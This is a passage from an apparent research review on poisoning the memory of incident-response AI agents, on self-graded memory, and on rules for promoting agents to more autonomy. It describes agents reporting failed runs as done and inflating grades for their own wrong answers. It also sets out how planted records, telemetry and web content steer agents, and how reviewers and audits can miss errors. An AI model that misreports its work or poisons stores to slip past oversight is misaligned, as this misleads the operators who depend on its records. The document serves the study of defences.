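False telemetry also weakens the live check that works against many wrong and outdated records, because an attacker who controls both the record and the readings that seem to confirm it could get the record past the check. The agent would be safer relying on measurements that outsiders can't write directly, such as the database's own count of open connections.

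Planted records can also do harm without causing an obviously bad action. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) describes a network monitor that used its history of past attacks to decide how long to record traffic after an anomaly. With a genuine history or none, it chose a reasonable period, such as 34 seconds. After the researchers added 20 false entries about severe attacks, the monitor recorded for longer, produced a much larger file and took longer to detect problems. This was a demonstration with no success rate, and the researchers added the entries by editing the history file directly.

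Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, examined how much of a store an attacker would have to control. Their detector retrieves the five past traffic records most similar to new traffic, and a language model uses them to classify it. The store held 2,000 records. Apurba and colleagues added records of attacks that they had relabelled as harmless, then measured the detector's F1 score:

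F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each class of traffic, precision is the share of the detector's assignments to that class that were right, and recall is the share of the real cases that it found. The table shows F1, which combines the two, averaged over ten classes. The defence in the last column works mainly by moving a record down the search results if its label doesn't match the labels of similar records.

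| Planted records, as a share of the store | F1 without the defence | F1 with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

One or two planted records made no difference. At poisoning levels of 5% and above, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one, probably because the defence also displaced useful genuine records. Apurba and colleagues report that the defended detector "recovers" 57% of the clean score at the highest level of poisoning, but the undefended detector keeps 62%. The detector was also weak to begin with. XGBoost, a standard method that doesn't use a language model, scored 0.678 on the same traffic without poisoning.

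### Do the tests make attacks too easy?

Some of these experiments give the attacker a lot of help. Zambare and colleagues edited a file on the agent's machine, and few real attackers could supply 30% of a company's security records. MPBench often puts the planted text straight into the model's input instead of making the agent find it, although it labels the text as untrusted. Torres and colleagues tested each planted message with a request it was designed to affect. A real user might never make that request, though a common fault such as a payments slowdown may well recur.

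The agent's memory may also be unrealistically empty. Yang and colleagues tested this by loading about 50 earlier conversations before the attack, in sequences that mixed all four types of work. With those conversations loaded, Letta retrieved the planted text in 8% of later tasks, down from 56% without them, and never acted on it. Across the five systems, the agent acted on the text in at most 5.3% of later tasks.

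Even so, a low rate per task can add up. With Memora, the system with the 5.3% rate, the agent acted on the planted text at least once in 45% of the sequences. An incident agent may handle far more tasks than one of these sequences contains.

Memory systems that select and rewrite information before storing it stopped most attempts at the older attacks tested in *MemPoison*. Each agent started with 2,000 genuine records. AgentPoison succeeded 43% to 72% of the time when the system stored text unchanged, but at most 2% of the time with LangMem and Mem0, and 6% to 31% with A-Mem. MINJA succeeded at most 26% of the time with these three systems. The new attack in *MemPoison* succeeded 77% to 95% of the time, but only when a later request contained a phrase chosen by the attacker, who would need a way to get it into the request.

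In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had 1,000 genuine memories, including ones with the right answers. Planted web content still steered the agents 73% of the time on average, across 12 combinations of agent software and memory system. With 3,000 genuine memories, the rate was 59% to 69% in the four settings they tested.

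This doesn't necessarily contradict the low rates in MemoryDojo. Zang and colleagues asked questions on the topic that the attacker had targeted, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many unrelated ones. Targeting also helps explain why one or two records had no effect on the intrusion detector. Those were ordinary attack records with changed labels, not written to match a particular query. A full store probably protects an agent much better against a careless attacker than against one who knows which faults tend to recur.

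Returning more search results can either help or hinder an attack. When Zang and colleagues cut the number of results from five to one, their attack's success rate fell from 67–73% to 34–39%, because the search was less likely to include the planted memory. But once a planted record is in the results, genuine records beside it can weaken its effect. Apurba and colleagues added a malicious instruction to one retrieved record, which changed the detector's answer 35–55% of the time when that record was alone and 0.6–2.4% of the time when four clean records were beside it.

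None of these experiments planted a false postmortem in a large store of genuine incidents, so it remains uncertain how often such an attack would succeed against incident agents. For these agents, the most important result in *MemPoison* is probably that the older attacks failed, which suggests that an attack tuned for one kind of storage may not work on another.

### Poisoning that looks like a model fault

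If the payments agent keeps restarting the service and never rolls back the tampered release, an engineer who reads the log will see that the model missed an obvious cause and may conclude that it is bad at diagnosis.

*The Misattribution Gap* (2026) tested whether existing methods for tracing an agent's failures make the same mistake. It used 64 harmful outcomes, all caused by poisoned memory, and three methods:

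- A method that considers how changes to the log would affect the outcome blamed the model in all 64 cases.
- A method that looks for patterns in the whole log was right 50% of the time, compared with a baseline of 53.5% for ordinary failures.
- A method that follows the model's written reasoning found all 64 cases ambiguous.

The log of a poisoned session contains a forbidden action, no security alerts and a memory entry that reads like a legitimate policy. A faulty model with a genuine policy in its memory could produce the same log. Any method that uses only the log must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

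The result doesn't show that investigators must always blame the model, because all 64 cases involved poisoning. A method that always suspected the memory would have scored 100% on them but would fail when the model was at fault. *The Misattribution Gap* also assumes, without testing it, that an organisation with an unclear result will retrain the model.

If the organisation retrains its model or switches to another company's, the planted entry stays in the store, and the retrained or replacement model can retrieve it and fail again. The entry survives because nobody has thought to delete it, whereas faulty lessons can return after deletion because agents write them again.

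A better test is to run the incident again without the suspect entry. If the agent now finds the bad release, the entry probably caused the earlier mistake. Engineers can do this only if they know which entries the agent retrieved, but keeping every log in full is expensive. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes (short fingerprints that show whether a text has changed), with pointers to the content. It also describes a diagnosis system that logs its work in four stages, so engineers can find the stage that failed, fix it and replay the rest.

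### How much protection the defences give

| Defence | Without it | With it | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for untrusted origin (Zang and colleagues) | 67–73% of attacks succeed | 51–56% succeed | Not part of the comparison |
| Resolving contradictions between memories (Zang and colleagues) | 67–73% succeed | 41–48% succeed | Not part of the comparison |
| Strictest admission check (Torres and colleagues) | About 98% stored | 15% stored with three models, 77% with Llama | Small loss |
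| Same check, plus screening at retrieval (Torres and colleagues) | About 60% acted on | Under 12% with three models, 20% with Llama | Answer scores mostly fell by 0.01–0.04 |
| Cleaning telemetry (*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*) | Agents compromise their own clusters | The attacks fail | No loss of normal performance |

The rows cover different attacks and use different measures, so their results can't be ranked against each other. Both Zang and colleagues and Torres and colleagues tested attackers who didn't know about the defences. An attacker who knew about them would probably succeed more often.

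Origin labels mark memories that came from outside tools, and the agent gives those memories less weight. With the labels, the search still returned the planted memories almost as often, and the agent acted on many of them. The label is also too broad for an incident agent, because most of its genuine evidence comes from tools too. A more useful label would record who could have written the text.

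The strictest check by Torres and colleagues asks a model to score each proposed memory from 0 to 1 on seven points. It rejects the memory at once if the score for harmlessness is below 0.6. Otherwise, it computes

F = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × N

C is the average score for source and sensitivity. N is the average score for four other points: whether the memory contradicts existing ones, gives instructions, can be verified and has a clear use. The check rejects the memory if F is below 0.4, and a second model then looks for signs that the memory manipulated the first.

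Suppose a false repair note arrives in a support ticket. It might score 0 for its untrusted source and 1 for containing nothing sensitive, which would make C 0.5 and add 0.3 to F. The note would then pass with an N of only 0.25. Rejecting it therefore depends mostly on the harmlessness score, which is low for any memory that could change the agent's behaviour. Repair records are meant to change the agent's behaviour, so the check might also reject many good ones.

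Some evidence supports this concern. Four of the five agents in the study mostly stored facts, while the fifth, ExpeL, stored plans that had worked before, which are more like runbooks. ExpeL seemed to do worse on ordinary tasks as the checks became stricter. The small losses in the table are for A-Mem, so an incident agent might lose more.

Cleaning the telemetry has the best reported result, but the summary in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives no figures. The method uses the structure of the telemetry, presumably to separate text that outsiders can write from readings the system produces. It wouldn't stop an attacker who uses a support ticket or an employee's account.

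Zambare and colleagues recommend rollback, which means restoring the memory to an earlier state that the organisation trusts, but they didn't test it. MemoryDojo suggests rollback could be useful because deleting only the original entry would leave behind any copies that the memory system created or changed after the attack. Such copies were among the results in 37% to 63% of the later tasks where the agent retrieved the tuned text, depending on the memory system.

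But rollback also removes genuine records. If an agent handles ten incidents a week and the attack happened three months ago, engineers would have to discard or recheck about 130 records. They would also need to know when the attack happened. Restoring the memory wouldn't remove the tampered release from production either. If each record listed the older records the agent retrieved before writing it, engineers could trace the planted entry's copies and delete only those and the entry itself.

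## Theory and tests of agents that grade their own records

A store can fill up with false successes even without an attacker. When the payments agent restarts the service and response times recover, the agent itself or a closely related model often decides whether to record a success. This judgment is called a self-grade.

### Why the agent seldom knows whether it was right

Unlike a benchmark, a live system has no answer key. Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, point out that a deployed agent usually has no reward signal, hidden test or person to confirm that it succeeded. It therefore can't tell a useful lesson from a misleading one.

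Li and colleagues built this uncertainty into their tests of the Self-Defining Operator. When the agent submitted a diagnosis, it received only a neutral acknowledgement, so it wrote its playbook without knowing whether the diagnosis was right. The agent diagnosed about a quarter of the 200 incidents wrongly or incompletely, so some of its playbooks probably contained a wrong cause.

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking its work against known correct answers. In calendar experiments by Xu and colleagues, agents reported nearly every failed run as done. Nakayashiki found that even a correctly observed failure can mislead an agent if it happened by chance.

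### A model of inflated grades

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, describe each stored record with three numbers. The grade r is the score the agent gave it, and the true value U is 1 if the record is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The bias is the difference between them:

b = r − U

If the wrong payments entry has a grade of 0.8, its bias is also 0.8. The model also counts n, the number of times the agent reuses the record. What Asadolahi and colleagues call the Echo Gap exists when two conditions hold:

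- Wrong records have higher grades than they deserve: E[b | U = 0] > 0, where E means the average.
- Among wrong records, the agent reuses the most overrated ones most: Cov(b, n | U = 0) > 0, where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

Both conditions are easy to meet. Grades can't fall below 0, so the first holds if any wrong record gets credit. The second almost always holds if the search favours high grades. The practical question is how large the inflation is.

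Asadolahi and colleagues had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the method for establishing the right answers varied.

The questions were also very hard. In one set of 300 records, Haiku had marked 144 answers as correct, but only 15 of them were. It had therefore accepted at least 45% of its wrong answers in that set, so the rate evidently varies between sets.

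### What inflation does to a search ranked by grade

Suppose a store has W wrong records and R correct ones, and the search picks a record with a probability proportional to e^(grade/T). The lower the temperature T, the more strongly the search favours high grades.

With honest grades, every wrong record would have 0 and every correct one 1. Inflation raises the wrong records to b. The wrong records' share of all retrievals then grows by a factor of

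A = e^(b/T) × (W + R e^(1/T)) / (W e^(b/T) + R e^(1/T))

In an example with 10 wrong records and 90 correct ones, the inflation b is 0.8 and the temperature T is 0.5, so e^(b/T) is about 4.95 and e^(1/T) is about 7.39.

- With honest grades, the wrong records' share is 10 / (10 + 90 × 7.39), or about 1.5%.
- With inflated grades, it is 10 × 4.95 / (10 × 4.95 + 90 × 7.39), or about 6.9%.

The factor A is therefore about 4.7, but the wrong records' share, 6.9%, is still less than the 10% that picking records at random would give. At a temperature of 0.1, A rises to about 2,900, yet the share only goes from 0.0005% to 1.5%. Even if every wrong record had the highest possible grade, the share would be 10%. In this model, inflated grades can cancel the benefit of ranking by grade, but they can't make the search worse than a random choice.

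Real searches also depend on how well a record matches the new incident, which the formula leaves out. If the wrong payments entry is the only close match for a slowdown, the agent will probably retrieve it no matter what grades the other 99 records have.

### Trust when the search ignores grades

Many systems retrieve records by similarity alone, so a grade can't change which records the agent sees. It can still change how much the agent relies on them. Asadolahi and colleagues define a record's influence as its chance of retrieval multiplied by the trust the agent places in it. If τ(b) is the trust in a record with grade b, inflation increases the influence of wrong records by a factor of

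A = τ(b) / τ(0)

For example, an agent might give a repair marked "successful" three times as much weight as one marked "failed". Wrongly marking the payments restart as successful would then triple its influence, even though the search would return it no more often. If the search also ranked records by grade, as in the example with 100 records, the two effects together would multiply the restart's influence by about 14.

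### What a checker has to get right

One remedy is to have a checker grade the records again. The checker needs evidence about each record beyond its stored grade, because no formula that uses only that grade can separate a correct record from a wrong one with the same grade. Lowering every grade by the same amount, for example, would achieve little because the records would stay in the same order.

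Asadolahi and colleagues require that the checker's scores track the truth and that its errors not follow the agent's original bias. They call these two requirements the Error-Independence Assumption. A checker that gives every record the same grade as the agent fails the second completely, because its errors are identical to the agent's.

The mathematics shows how much a partly independent checker can help. If V is the checker's score, its error is V − U. Split that error into a part that follows the agent's bias and an unrelated part:

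V − U = βb + η

A β of 0 means that the checker's errors don't follow the bias, and a β of 1 means that they repeat it in full. The correction moves each grade part of the way towards the checker's score. With the best possible step size, it reduces the variance of the bias, which measures how unevenly grades are inflated, by

(1 − β)² Var(b)² / ((1 − β)² Var(b) + Var(η))

Suppose Var(b) is 1 and Var(η) is 0.25. A checker with a β of 0 could remove 80% of the variance, one with a β of 0.5 could remove 50%, and one with a β of 0.9 could remove only about 4%. If β is 1 or more, no correction of this kind helps.

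Asadolahi and colleagues call independence a necessary condition, but under their formula it is a matter of degree, so a checker that shares half of the agent's bias can still help somewhat.

### Why a stronger judge can fail

Researchers tested several checkers on the 300 records that Haiku had written and graded. Before any correction, Haiku's grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no relationship.

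| Checker | Its scores' correlation with the truth | Its errors' correlation with Haiku's bias | Corrected grades' correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku answering again, to test consistency | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku as a hostile judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
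| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

More capable GPT judges tracked the truth better, but the two larger ones also tended to make the same errors as Haiku. Models trained on similar text may well rate the same false answer as plausible. Averaging didn't remove the problem, because the errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

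GPT-5.4 improved the grades slightly, but the check against retrieved evidence improved them far more because it used information that wasn't already in a model. But documents often contain the answer to a factual question, whereas the cause of a new outage may not be written down anywhere.

### The database-query test

Asadolahi and colleagues then tested whether more accurate grades lead to better work. Their agent wrote queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, to answer the 1,534 questions in the BIRD benchmark. For each question, the memory agent retrieved the four most similar earlier cases and saw their grades. The search ignored the grades, so inflated grades could do harm only by making the agent trust the retrieved cases too much.

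Their correction method, LUCID, lowered a record's grade if the query showed one of these signs of failure:

- It crashed, timed out or gave different results on two identical runs.
- It returned nothing when the question called for an answer.
- It searched for a name or similar value that wasn't in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied it from another case.

| Agent | Correct answers |
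|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 56.9% |

The memory figures are averages over two orderings of the questions. LUCID's gain was 1.9 percentage points in one ordering (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the other (2.1 to 5.6). LUCID changed only the grades, so these gains are good evidence that the agent had trusted some records too much.

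LUCID missed many of the wrong records, but 90% of those it flagged were wrong. Its flags help on average if that proportion exceeds

h / (g + h)

where g is the gain from distrusting a wrong record and h is the loss from distrusting a correct one. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. If losing a good record did nine times as much harm, the threshold would be 90% and LUCID would only break even. A playbook for a rare but severe outage might be that valuable.

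### Does the store get worse over time?

Asadolahi and colleagues also argue that self-graded errors build up as the agent learns from its own mistakes. The memory agent was wrong 32% of the time when it retrieved no wrong records marked correct, and 61% of the time when all the records it retrieved were of that kind. The pattern held at each of BIRD's three difficulty levels. But questions within a level vary, and an agent that fails on one question may fail on similar ones for the same reason, even without wrong records in memory.

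Their main evidence is the share of records marked correct that were actually wrong. If x is the agent's error rate, ℓ the share of wrong answers it marks correct (76%) and s the share of right answers it marks correct (90%), that share is

xℓ / (xℓ + (1 − x)s)

Using the 32% error rate alone gives a prediction of 28%. A model with feedback, in which bad records cause further errors, predicts 45%. The observed figure was 42%, and Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that feedback explains the difference between 28% and 42%.

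Lenient grading alone can explain the bad records more simply. The 32% comes only from questions with clean retrieved cases, which were probably easier than average. Over all the questions, the self-graded agent was wrong 46% of the time, and putting that rate into the formula gives 42% without any feedback. The agent with no memory was wrong 47.6% of the time, so the same grader would have produced a store that was about 43% wrong. The test therefore doesn't show that feedback made the store worse.

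### The case for self-judged memory

Self-graded memory also beat having no memory in this test, but only by 1.6 points, or about 25 questions. Asadolahi and colleagues give no margin of error for that difference, so it could be due to chance.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) found larger gains with *ReasoningBank*, the memory method whose instructions Nakayashiki later used. After each task, the agent's own model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes up to three lessons. For a new task, the agent receives the lessons from the most similar earlier task.

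| Tasks and model | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Websites, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Websites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

On the shopping tasks, the judge was correct on 72.7% of attempts. Lessons from attempts it labeled as failures still raised success on those tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

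Ouyang and colleagues also replaced the judge with simulated judges of varying accuracy. Success rates were similar when the judge was 70% to 90% accurate and highest when it was always right. They conclude that the method tolerates errors by the judge.

However, the simulated errors were random. If a judge wrongly approves a random fifth of payments repairs, the other records of the same fault will mostly contradict the bad ones. A real judge with the same overall accuracy might instead approve every restart that clears the alarm, and then all the records of that fault would agree on the wrong repair.

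The benefit may also be smaller with newer models. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) gave a plain agent up to 15 steps per task on the same websites, and an agent with ReasoningBank up to 10. The plain agent also saw web pages with duplicated text removed. The plain agent succeeded more often with all three models tested, for example 44.8% against 39.3% with Gemini 3 Flash. It processed less text with two of the models and somewhat more with GPT-5.4-mini.

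The agents had different step limits, so this comparison is about how to use a budget and doesn't show that the lessons themselves did harm. In a separate test on office software, both agents succeeded 55.6% of the time.

### A separate judge of the application's health

The separate agent that judged the health of Li and colleagues' 11 applications was a more independent check. This health judge sent the first agent back whenever an application wasn't working. As mentioned earlier, far more applications passed the outside test with the judge than without it, but the judge also added time and cost:

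| Version | Working applications | Average time | Average text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 4 of 11 | 46 minutes | 6.2 million tokens |
| With health judge | 11 of 11 | 107 minutes | 21.9 million tokens |

The single agent mostly failed by leaving jobs unfinished. Sometimes it left out a database that the application needed, and sometimes it stopped before starting every service. Li and colleagues think the agent lost sight of the overall goal as building and configuring the services filled its working context.

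The judge started with a fresh context and a person's written description of a healthy application. It turned this description into programs that test the live system, looked for failures the programs would miss, and revised the programs. They remain in place as alarms during normal operation and are meant to stop the repairing agent from redefining success.

Seven applications worked only with the judge and none worked only without it, which is unlikely to be chance. But the version with the judge also took 2.3 times as long and used 3.5 times as much text. Li and colleagues didn't try making the single agent keep working for 107 minutes, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra work.

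### Ten labels from an expert

An organisation could also ask a person to grade a few of the agent's early tasks. Asgari and colleagues estimated the value of ten such grades in each of five simulated settings. Three involved customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and two involved writing code to operate everyday apps. They used the benchmark's answer key in place of a human expert.

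They tried the labels in two systems, both running on GPT-5.5. In SelfSuite, their own system, the agent's model reads the public rules and writes a small set of judges, which then stay fixed. If the judges reject an attempt, the agent tries once more. The labels were used to adjust the judges. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), an existing method, keeps a growing list of lessons, and the first lessons came from the ten graded tasks.

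| System | No labels | Ten labels per setting | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfSuite | 82.4% | 84.4% | 2.0 (0.2 to 3.8) |
| ACE | 81.2% | 84.0% | 2.8 (−4.6 to 10.2) |

A plain agent scored 76.4%. ACE gained 6.4 points on the customer-service tasks, but the interval ran from −5.0 to 17.8, so the benefit is uncertain. The version with labels also had ten more tasks to learn from, so a fairer comparison would have given the other version the same ten tasks without labels.

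Most of SelfSuite's gain may have come from keeping one fixed set of judges instead of writing a new set for each repetition, or from chance. The procedure used six labels to propose a change to the judges and accepted it only if it improved agreement with the other four. Only the change to the judges for the shop passed this test. The judges for the app tasks didn't change, so the labels can't explain the 3.2 points those tasks gained. The customer-service tasks gained only 0.8 points.

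SelfSuite also shows that self-grading can be too strict. On the airline tasks, its unadjusted judges passed only 6% of attempts, although about two-thirds were successful. This strictness was useful because rejection led to a second attempt. In a separate test, removing that attempt lowered success by 7.8 points. Unlike repeating a simulated task, repeating a repair on a live service may be unsafe.

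### How independent each check is

None of these checks is fully independent of both the agent and its evidence. The table shows how each might apply to the payments entry, which describes a successful restart but lists the cause as the database instead of the leaking release.

| Check | Who or what judges | New evidence | Would it expose the wrong cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion from another model | A different model | None | Probably not, if the model also finds the explanation plausible |
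| Check against retrieved evidence | A checker that reads outside sources | Documents | Only if they include something like the deployment log |
| LUCID | Fixed rules, with no model | How the agent's command behaved | No, because the restart ran normally |
| Health judge | The agent's own model, with a fresh context | Tests of the live application | Not until the leak causes trouble again |
| SelfSuite | The agent's own model | The state of the system after the attempt | Probably not, if the service looks healthy |
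| Expert grades | A person | Whatever that person investigates | Yes, if the person investigates this incident thoroughly |

The health judge was only partly independent. It had separate instructions and tested the application directly, but both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they may overlook the same kinds of fault. Asgari and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in SelfSuite. With Claude Opus 4.8 on the telephone company's tasks, the judges gave failed attempts slightly higher scores than successful ones.

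The expert in Asgari and colleagues' study was unrealistically reliable, because the answer key was always right. Real engineers can misread an incident, as one did when blaming a database after its active sessions fell from 391 to 52. They may also be inclined to agree with an agent's explanation if they have just read it. Asking engineers for their own diagnosis before showing them the agent's answer would make their grades more independent.

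If the checker searches the organisation's incident records, it may find five earlier restarts that the agent marked as successful and take them as confirmation of the agent's diagnosis. The deployment log would be a better source, because the diagnosis doesn't affect what the log contains.

Delaying the grade would also help for many records. Four minutes after the restart, the payments service looks healthy whether the cause was an overloaded database or a leak. A few hours later, a steady rise in open connections at normal traffic would point to the leak. Until then, the agent could save the record as unconfirmed, so it wouldn't count as a success in later repairs or towards a higher autonomy level.

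## Granting autonomy on a record the agent also relies on

An organisation that counts an unconfirmed repair as a success may mislead the next investigation, and may also treat that success as a reason to let the agent act without approval. Several recent proposals describe how an agent could earn this permission, most of them based on its track record.

### Levels of authority

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. A capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult a person before every action, and a weaker one can run unattended on a simple task. Their five levels describe the user's role, from operator at the lowest to observer at the highest. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead defines five levels by how much accountability an organisation will accept for the agent,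 and labels the human role from "hands on" to "mind off".

For incident response, Zhao and colleagues use five levels of authority:

| Level | What the system may do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Score or rank the data it receives | Interpret the results and act |
| L1 | Retrieve, explain and recommend | Choose the evidence and carry out repairs |
| L2 | Run its own read-only queries | Approve conclusions and make all changes |
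| L3 | Carry out a limited action after explicit approval | Authorise each action |
| L4 | Carry out pre-approved, reversible actions | Set the policy and review exceptions |

At L3, the payments agent proposes a restart and waits for an engineer, who is the person most likely to notice the leaking release. At L4, the agent restarts the service itself, and an engineer may never look at the case.

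### Rules for promotion

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, set out a detailed promotion rule. The agent has a separate level for each skill. It begins by observing, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then produces work that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The system examines a window W of consecutive outputs. It sets c(x) to 1 if a person had to correct output x and to 0 otherwise, then computes the correction rate:

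ρ(W) = (1 / |W|) × Σ c(x)

After the first level, the agent moves up only if all of these conditions hold:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
- Enough of the outputs pass a validated quality scorer, if the organisation has one.
- A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

Weber and Taneja give no number for the limit. In their pilot, a language model scored answers to 40 to 60 prompts per condition, so the pilot didn't test whether agents promoted under the rule go on to do good work.

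If an agent must lower its correction rate to qualify for autonomy, one that has never needed a correction can't qualify, while one whose reviewers are losing interest may qualify easily. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend monitoring the reviewers, including through "seeded checks", which presumably means putting known errors in the work they review.

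The corrections also go into the agent's memory, and it retrieves them for later tasks, so the same human judgements are used both to guide the agent and to grade it.

Another proposed rule, from a practitioner, is to promote an agent once people approve about 95% of its actions without changes. Jarmak (2026) discusses it in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and notes that no measurement supports the figure. Jarmak would also record what people changed. If only approvals were counted, an engineer who corrected the target of every database query before approving it would give the agent a 100% approval rate, even though every query would have been wrong without the correction.

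Other proposals use several measures at once. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) gives a network-repair agent more autonomy based on its success rate, its share of unnecessary or incorrect actions, and how often people override it. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) scores an agent as 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk, and describes these weights as uncalibrated design values. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires a higher pass mark in simulated tests for each higher level of autonomy, but leaves engineers to choose the marks.

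Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured a baseline from 45 coding-agent sessions by one developer. Of the 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing files, only 136 (42%) had any check between the edit and the completion. They propose a target of 95% before agents may build on one another's work without step-by-step approval. However, their prototype records only that a check ran, not whether it passed, so an agent could reach 95% with failing tests.

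The numbers in these proposals therefore rest on judgement, not on evidence that agents above the threshold cause less harm than agents below it.

### A perfect score from a faulty store

Suppose an agent handles 100 incidents and always follows its store, which has the wrong cause for 30 of them. If the organisation marks the agent's answers against the same store, the agent scores 100%, even though it is right only 70% of the time.

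Human review may not reveal the difference. If the reviewers have read the same runbook and miss nine errors in ten, they correct only 3 of the 30 wrong answers. The agent then passes both a 5% limit on corrections and a 95% threshold for unmodified approvals, with rates of 3% and 97%.

More generally, let e be the agent's true error rate and m the share of errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers never "correct" a right answer, then

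correction rate = e × (1 − m)

With m at 90%, a 5% limit would pass an agent that was wrong half the time.

Weber and Taneja's rule also requires the correction rate to fall, which sounds like a safeguard. Suppose the same 100 kinds of incident return in every window, each correction repairs the store, and reviewers catch a tenth of the remaining errors each time:

| Window | Wrong diagnoses per 100 | Correction rate |
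|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 27.0 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 24.3 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 21.9 | 2.2% |

In the fourth window, the rate is below the limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. A manager could then authorise promotion for an agent that was still wrong 22% of the time.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers have a fresh chance of catching an error each time it occurs. If 27 of the errors match what reviewers learned from the runbook, they will probably miss the same 27 every time. The correction rate then drops from 3% to zero after one window, which looks like rapid learning, even though the agent is still wrong 27% of the time.

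### What a blind audit can detect

A blind audit of a random sample of incidents, like the one proposed earlier for recorded causes, would give an independent estimate if it also hid the runbook and the agent's answer. If the auditors recognise every error they meet, the chance that n cases reveal none is

(1 − e)^n

| True error rate | Chance that 20 cases reveal no error | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
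|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08% | 9 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

With the 30% error rate, an audit of 20 cases would find no errors less than once in 1,000 times, but with a 5% rate it would find none about 36% of the time. Twenty clean cases rule out only error rates above roughly 14%, at 95% confidence. They would be good evidence that a store is not as faulty as the one in the example, but poor evidence that an agent meets a 5% limit.

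The auditors' independence can matter more than the number of cases they examine. If they had read the runbook and missed nine errors in ten, they would find no errors in 20 cases about 54% of the time. They would need to examine about 234 cases to have the same chance of finding an error as they would by examining 20 blind.

Planting known errors in the review queue gives another estimate. Suppose a manager adds 20 wrong diagnoses and the reviewers catch two. They appear to catch 10% of errors, so a 3% correction rate implies a true error rate of about 30%. With only 20 planted errors, their real catch rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, but even 32% would imply a true error rate of about 9%, well over the limit. The planted errors have to resemble the store's own, because reviewers will more easily catch a wrong diagnosis that contradicts the runbook than one that agrees with it.

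Any practical audit may be too small to measure the risk of rare but severe failures. Jarmak concludes that the local record of an action with this risk can't justify wider autonomy, even if every observed outcome has been clean.

### Agreement with past practice

In the example, the organisation used the store as its answer key. Marking an agent against responders' past actions is a less obvious version of the same mistake. Agrawal and Babu mined 39 playbooks from a public log of IT incidents and compared them with 6,934 incidents they had held back. They report that the playbooks covered 84.3% of the held-back incidents. In 75.1%, the responders' actions included every step of the playbook in order, and in another 9.2% the actions and the playbook overlapped substantially.

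The 84.3% measures agreement with past practice. The test reduced each incident to a sequence drawn from nine kinds of action, such as reassigning or resolving it, and did not check whether anyone had found the right cause. Agrawal and Babu write that covered incidents have a fixed procedure "that works", but coverage shows only that responders kept using it. If engineers had always restarted the payments service, a playbook that recommended restarts would have excellent coverage even though the release was still leaking.

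Agrawal and Babu's method for finding detours could penalise the right repair, because it flags actions that are common in slow cases. If a restart closes an incident in four minutes and a rollback takes forty, the method might flag the rollback even if it was the right repair. They warn that an action's link to slow repairs doesn't prove that it caused the delay.

Once an agent follows these playbooks, its own incidents enter the log, and coverage rises even if no diagnosis has improved. A score that can rise this way does not meet the error-independence condition of Asadolahi and colleagues. Meta avoided the most direct form of this problem by hiding the reviewed reference answers from Diviner during investigations.

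### Reviewers with the same blind spot

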